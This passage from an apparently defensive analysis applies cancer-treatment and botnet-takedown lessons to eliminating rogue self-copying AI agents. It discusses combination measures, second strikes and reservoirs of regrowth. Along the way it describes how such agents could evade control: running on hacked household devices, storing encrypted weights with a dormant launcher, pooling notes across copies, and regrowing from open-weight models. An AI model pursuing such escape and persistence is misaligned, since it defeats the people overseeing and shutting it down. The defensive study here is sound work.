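Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to ovarian cancer in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*. They report that adjusting the dose of carboplatin made treatment more effective without raising the daily dose, because the resistant cells were less fit. They suggest that future clinical trials could track those cells through tumour DNA in the blood.

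### Whether defenders could tolerate some copies

Adaptive therapy conflicts with keeping a rogue population small by takedowns. Crowding slows growth substantially only when a population is near its carrying capacity. At 1 per cent of capacity, it slows growth by only 1 per cent, so the ordinary copies barely slow the growth of the hard-to-find ones. Compute denial avoids the conflict because it lowers the carrying capacity itself, and a population of 1,000 with a carrying capacity of 1,000 is both small and fully crowded.

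Even near capacity, ordinary copies might not compete with hard-to-find ones. A copy may be hard to find because it runs somewhere the others do not, such as on household devices instead of rented servers. Copies that rent processors compete mainly with the cloud company's legitimate customers, who use far more computing power, so removing other rogue copies would free up little for the rest. Competition is more plausible among copies that break into the same kind of vulnerable machine.

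Ordinary copies might even help the hard-to-find ones by sending them money or notes or by joining their attacks, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of copies that pool their work. A hard-to-find copy could also teach the others how it hides. These competitors would then become hard to find too, and tolerating a large population would have the opposite of the effect defenders wanted.

The copies that defenders left running would also do damage. They would have to earn or steal the money for their processors, or use other people's machines. Hansen and colleagues note that some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, have no acceptable number of microbes. The same would be true of agents able to attack a hospital or a power grid, because a single one could do serious harm.

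Defenders would also lack anything like PSA. Zhang and colleagues assumed that sensitive and resistant cells produce about the same amount of it, so a rise in PSA would reveal growth in either. But defenders would count rogue copies with the same detection tools that hard-to-find copies evade. If they paused removals whenever the count fell, they might give a hidden lineage room to grow.

Tolerating copies would make sense only if defenders could not remove them all, the copies did little harm, and the hard-to-find ones depended on the same machines as the others. Otherwise, defenders who find a copy should remove it and secure the machine. But they should not let a partial removal campaign run for months, since that gives hard-to-find copies time and an advantage.

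### Several measures at once

Defenders can also make resistance rarer by using several measures together, so that a copy survives only if it evades all of them. For example, they might search servers for the copies' files, cancel the accounts that pay for them and cut off the channel they use to communicate. If the measures work independently and one copy in 100,000 evades each, one copy in 10 billion evades two of them. The table shows how many such copies a population of 100,000 would contain on average.

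| Measures to evade | If one copy in 100,000 evades each | If one copy in 100 evades each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1,000 |
| Two | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Three | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 |

Doctors use the same reasoning when they combine drugs. Read and colleagues cite a World Health Organization example in which a malaria parasite has a one in a trillion chance of becoming resistant to one drug, and a one in a trillion trillion chance of becoming resistant to two unrelated drugs. Read and colleagues prefer combining drugs to raising the dose of one, because it reduces new resistance without giving the greatest possible advantage to mutants that resist a single drug. The HIV data suggested that modern treatment may work so well partly because resistance requires several mutations at once.

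Adding a measure can achieve far more than reducing the number of copies. Cutting the population from 100,000 to 1,000 divides every figure in the table by 100, while adding an independent measure that one copy in 100,000 evades divides it by 100,000. If agents are good enough at evasion that one copy in 100 gets past each measure, an extra measure helps only as much as that population cut. Even three such measures would then leave about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of 100,000 copies evades them all.

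The calculation fails if one trait evades several measures. Doctors call this cross-resistance, and Hansen, Woods and Read list it as one reason combinations are not always available. Suppose defenders search cloud servers, cancel the accounts that pay for them and check the identity of new customers. A copy that moves to hacked household devices evades all three. If one copy in a million made that move, a population of 100,000 would contain 0.1 such copies on average, a billion times the figure of 0.0000000001 in the table. Defenders should choose measures that fail for different reasons, so searching cloud servers and patching household devices would be a better pair than two ways of searching cloud servers.

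It also fails if defenders apply the measures one after another and the population has time to recover in between. Suppose defenders use one measure, and a single copy evades it and regrows to 100,000. Every copy now evades that measure, and on average one of them also evades the next. At each stage, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy gets through. If such a copy always founded a new population, the lineage would have a 25 per cent chance of surviving three measures in turn, compared with about one in 10 billion if it faced them all at once.

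Real responses could easily come in that order, because cloud companies can act within days while court orders and new regulations take months or years. Defenders could avoid this by waiting until several measures were ready, but the population would grow in the meantime. If it grew tenfold, the expected number of copies evading any combination of measures would also rise tenfold. A second measure can more than make up for that growth if the measures are independent and few copies evade each one. For example, if one copy in 100 evades each measure, waiting to use two together would leave a tenth as many copies as using one immediately. However, the damage done during the wait could outweigh that benefit.

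Sharing between copies also makes combined measures less effective. Without sharing, a copy that can evade searches but not account cancellations is lost when its account closes. If it had already exchanged notes with a copy that could evade cancellations but not searches, both could survive. The population would then need only one copy with each skill, instead of one with both. An agent that could reason about the defences might also work out the two solutions separately and combine them. Cutting communication between copies before a takedown would protect the advantage of using several measures, as long as the cut did not warn the agents of the takedown.

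### A second strike while numbers are low

In 2019 Robert Gatenby, Jingsong Zhang and Joel Brown, three of the researchers behind the prostate trial, proposed another approach for cancer, in which doctors would shrink a tumour with one treatment and then, before it recovered, switch to a different one to destroy it. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* explains that the idea came from how humans have driven species to extinction. The first blow leaves a small, less varied population, which a different second blow can destroy even if it would not have destroyed the original population. Each treatment stops before resistance to it develops, so doctors can use it again if the cancer survives.

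The treatment of childhood leukaemia may be the best example, though doctors did not design it with this theory in mind. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes how doctors use several drugs together to shrink the cancer and then switch repeatedly to other combinations. At St. Jude, an American children's hospital, the rate of long-term remission or cure rose from less than 10 per cent in 1962–1966 to more than 90 per cent in 2000–2017. New drugs also contributed, so the figures do not show how much the switching achieved.

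If defenders followed the takedown that left 1,100 copies with an independent measure that one copy in 100,000 could evade, the chance that any survivor evaded it would be only about 1 per cent. If they let the population regrow to 100,000 first, the chance would be 63 per cent. At one doubling every two days, that regrowth would take about 13 days, so they would need to have the second measure ready before they used the first. If instead one copy in 100 could evade the second measure, about 11 of the 1,100 would survive it, and defenders would need a third.

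*Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* simulated cancer patients and found that the best time to switch to a second drug was not always when the tumour was smallest. In some simulated patients, a few of the remaining cells already resisted the second drug, so switching at that point usually failed. Switching slightly later often worked, because by then cells that resisted the first drug had replaced those that resisted the second. Waiting too long let the tumour regrow and produce new resistant cells.

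Defenders would find it harder than doctors do to tell when numbers had reached their lowest point, because their counts would miss the hard-to-find copies. Continuing the first measure for longer would give those copies more time to spread. If the population doubles every few days, starting the second measure too early would usually be safer than starting it too late.

*Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* also compares two successive strikes with using both treatments together, and reports that two strikes did better when some mutations gave resistance to both drugs. Rogue agents give defenders a further reason to hold a measure back, because the agents cannot prepare for one they have not yet seen. Agents that survived a combined takedown would have encountered every defence at once and could start working on ways around all of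 them. However, a measure held in reserve does nothing to stop copies from surviving the first strike, and the agents might still learn of it from public documents or from other systems where defenders had used it.

A few rogue copies would not deteriorate the way a few cancer cells or animals would. But with less variety among them, they would be less likely to include one that could get round the second measure, and they might also have lost the help of other copies in breaking into new machines.

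## Regrowth after a takedown

A rogue population can persist even when all its lineages are dying out, as long as new copies keep arriving from outside. Suppose takedowns are heavy enough that the average copy leaves only 0.9 successors. Without arrivals, 1,000 copies would dwindle to one in about 65 generations. If ten new copies also arrived each generation from a reservoir, a source the defenders had not reached, the population would stop falling at about 100, where it would lose and gain ten copies per generation.

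With m arrivals per generation and R successors per copy, the population settles at

N = m/(1 − R)

| Successors per copy (R) | 1 arrival per generation | 10 arrivals | 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The formula holds only while R is below 1. Above that, the copies multiply by themselves until they run short of computing power.

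If defenders removed all 100 copies at once but left the reservoir open, the population would return to 50 in about seven generations and to 90 in about 22, or about two weeks and six weeks with two-day generations. A second takedown while numbers were low would remove the copies that had started since the first, but it would not affect the reservoir.

Defenders could find out whether a population depended on arrivals by tracing where its copies came from. When numbers are steady, the share of new copies that are arrivals equals 1 − R. If a tenth of the copies that defenders seized had no parent in the population, R would be about 0.9. This estimate would be too low if the defenders had missed a lineage. A count of the copies would be less informative, since chance alone would make a population that averages 100 vary between roughly 55 and 145.

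### How resupply affects adaptation

Resupply keeps a population going, but it can also stop improvements from building up. When R is 0.9, each arrival founds a lineage that averages ten copies before dying out. A variant 10 per cent better leaves 0.99 successors, so its lineage averages 100 copies but still dies out, and the improvement is lost. Only a variant more than 11 per cent better could grow without resupply. If one new copy in 100,000 were 22 per cent better, and so left 1.1 successors, the average wait for one to found a lasting lineage would be about 5,000 generations.

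This assumes that the arrivals carry no improvements. If copies save their notes where later arrivals will read them, an improvement can outlast the lineage that found it. Once all the arrivals had the 10 per cent improvement, each copy would leave an average of 0.99 successors, and the population would settle at 1,000 copies instead of 100. A second improvement of the same size would raise R above 1, and the population could then sustain itself without new arrivals from the reservoir. Defenders would therefore gain more by destroying a lineage's saved notes than by deleting its copy of a public model, which the lineage could download again.

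### Where new copies could come from

Some arrivals would come from copies that the takedown missed because they ran on machines nobody had searched or in countries whose authorities did not take part. Defenders can reduce the number of these copies by searching and patching more machines, but hard-to-find copies would make up a larger share of those that remained.

A lineage could also keep its weights, code and notes in storage without running them. Stored files use no processors, so processor use would not reveal them as it might reveal a running copy. Something would still have to start them, such as a small program on a cheap machine that launched them when other copies stopped responding. Storage companies could look for files identical to known model weights, but encrypting the files would defeat that search. Deleting one stored copy would prevent regrowth from storage only if no others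 remained.

Defenders cannot eliminate the third reservoir, the open-weight models that companies have already published. A company can withdraw a model from its website, but it cannot delete every downloaded file. Compute denial would still make it harder for new copies to find somewhere to run, and takedowns would reduce the number of successors they leave. The new copies might also run a newer, more capable model than the ones they replace.

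People could restart the population too. In *AI 2027*, Ånestrand (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which the first rogue AIs appear after a company releases a sufficiently capable open model. Some users deploy it carelessly, and others release copies on purpose, often with some cryptocurrency to start with and usually with instructions to earn money. Later, a cloud company finds a secret military model running on its rented processors, and somebody there copies the weights and sells access to them. The scenario gives a plausible motive for restarting the population, since anyone who profited from the first copies would want to replace them, but it is not evidence of how often people would do so. Police can arrest these people and companies can close their accounts, if they can identify them.

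### Partial takedowns of botnets

The closest record of software populations being repeatedly cut back comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The infected machines usually find the criminals' servers by looking up domain names, so defenders often seize the names. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) checked how complete three such seizures had been. They started with the names in the court orders and searched historical records for other names that had pointed to the same machines or that malware had tried to contact. They then compared how often computers on a large North American network looked up each group of names.

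The first target was Kelihos, a botnet that sent about four billion spam messages a day. When Microsoft acted against it in September 2011, lookups of the seized domain names stopped. Nadji and colleagues judged the takedown largely successful, but new variants of Kelihos appeared soon afterwards. Its infected machines could also contact one another directly, which may have helped the botnet return.

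In September 2012 Microsoft took over the service that handled every domain name ending in 3322.org and redirected the names it considered malicious. The names malware was known to contact in the wider network received about 14 times as many lookups as the redirected ones. The malicious names Microsoft failed to recognise kept working, now with a professional-grade name service. In the third case, an action against a Zeus botnet in March 2012, Microsoft's seizures interfered with another group's existing takedown.

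Shutting down companies that host botnets has also had temporary effects. Spam fell by about two-thirds in 2008 after the shutdown of McColo, a hosting company that served criminals, but returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts.

Nadji and colleagues also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and found that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by seizing domain names alone. Takedowns had been going on for years by then, so this is weak evidence against the idea that imperfect control always produces populations that are harder to remove. It is weak because the researchers chose botnets that a security company was already tracking by their domain names, which would have excluded any that had adapted to work without them.

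### Two waves against booters

The most detailed measurements come from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. Booters do not copy themselves, so they can show how people replace services that are taken down but not how software evolves. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies two waves of police seizures. The first wave took down about half of the booters then operating. Some of the researchers had helped monitor and rank booters before that wave.

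| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time offline, for those that came back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of seized domains registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

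The researchers used four sources to count attacks. After the first wave of seizures, two networks of decoy servers recorded roughly half as many attacks per week. A security company's alerts for the type of attack that booters commonly sell fell by about 30 per cent, and the booters' own published counts fell by about 18 per cent. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so the seizures may have caused only part of the drop.

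After being seized, booters drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits at their new addresses than at their old ones, yet the number of attacks returned to its previous level. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that customers found other services. Attacks could recover because the police had seized only websites, leaving in place the demand for attacks and the people willing to supply them.

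An earlier British campaign tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped rising for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. Action against a reservoir can therefore have a longer effect than a takedown, but defenders may have to keep it up.

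The second wave also shows a kind of selection. Nine of its 11 targets had already come back once, and this time all 11 returned. If each had had the first wave's 52 per cent chance of returning, all 11 would have returned only about once in 1,300 times. The first wave had apparently driven out the less committed operators, which Vu and colleagues consider a possible explanation. It selected among people who already differed in determination, just as a takedown can leave behind the AI copies that were already hard to find. The survivors had also learned to reopen faster after buying a new domain, and fewer of them registered their domains with American companies.

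The researchers do not expect police to eliminate booters permanently. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the study, says that police can keep pushing booters back "wave after wave", and that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers.

### Botnets that came back

The takedown of Emotet was more thorough than most. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities in eight countries took over a network of several hundred servers in January 2021 and redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers. Two people believed to have played key roles were arrested, and in April an operation led by German police removed the malware from infected machines, according to NetSec.news.

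Emotet returned almost ten months after its takedown. On 14 November 2021, according to Security Boulevard's *Emotet Proved Too Effective for Threat Actors to Abandon* (2022), the servers of another botnet, Trickbot, began telling the computers they controlled to download a new version of Emotet. The two groups had worked together before, so Emotet could regrow from machines that Trickbot had infected. People were also a source of regrowth. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought the operators of the Conti ransomware had strongly influenced the return, and Emotet's alleged leader was still evading arrest when SC Magazine's *More info on Emotet leader sought by international operation* appeared.

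The new Emotet was smaller than the old one. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and early March 2022, compared with more than 1.6 million for the old Emotet over a much longer period. The new version also had a new encryption method and no longer seemed to use infected machines as control servers.

It is unclear whether these changes made Emotet harder to remove. Its control servers stayed active for 29 days on average, compared with 38 days in 2019. The security firm ESET reported in WeLiveSecurity (2023) that the operators had since put a lot of effort into avoiding monitoring. But the botnet was inactive by the time of the report, and ESET thought this was most likely because the operators had failed to find a new way of attacking.

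Other botnets returned much sooner. When a group of companies shut down a later version of Kelihos, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). Vu and colleagues note that the LockBit ransomware group resurfaced a week after a coordinated police operation. Police dismantled the Qakbot botnet in 2023, according to Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame botnets disrupted after international action*, but it was a target again in May 2025. Riehle (2025) reports in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* that investigators from seven countries took down about 300 servers in that operation, which also targeted Trickbot.

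Defenders did better at stopping the operators of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, from regaining control. Later versions of Conficker generated 50,000 domain names a day, and the operators needed to register only one of them to send instructions. A group of companies and internet authorities worked out how the worm chose the names and registered all of them in advance. Nadji and colleagues credit this with keeping the operators locked out, although millions of machines remained infected years later, according to Vu and colleagues.

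This method would work much less well on rogue AI agents. A botnet machine depends on instructions from its operators, so defenders can neutralise it without finding it. The Conficker machines that defenders missed could not rebuild their network without an operator. An AI agent cut off from the others could still decide what to do next, earn money and make more copies, so any missed copy could restart the population.

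### Why worms have not overrun the internet

In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Boudry calls computer viruses and worms "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". They have been spreading and constantly changing since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect, and they have not taken over the internet. He grants that some feral AIs might escape attention and steal computing power, but he expects neither side to win the arms race decisively.

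The main weakness of the comparison is that those programs could not redesign themselves. Even malware that alters its own code to avoid recognition normally still does what its programmer wrote it to do. It cannot detect the loss of its servers and invent another way to communicate. Malware has needed people to do that, and people often stop. In the first wave, 23 of the 48 booters never reopened, mostly because their operators quietly gave up. An AI agent that could write code might do the operator's work itself, so the population could recover even if every person behind it had been arrested.

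The comparison also understates one advantage that defenders would have over rogue AIs. Far fewer machines could run a capable AI model than could run a worm. But rogue AIs would be better able to change than worms were.

These cases also provide very little evidence for or against the strategy's central claim, that smaller populations adapt more slowly. Emotet's operators changed its encryption and control network while it had few or no infected machines, because they could work on a new version without any copies running. Booter operators decided to register their domains elsewhere. People made these changes, so they do not show selection among chance variants, and the number of running copies did not limit them. Botnets and booters can help defenders estimate how quickly a population might return from its reservoirs, which took from about an hour to almost ten months in these cases. To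 find out whether keeping numbers low slows adaptation, researchers would need to observe software that changes without human help, at several population sizes.
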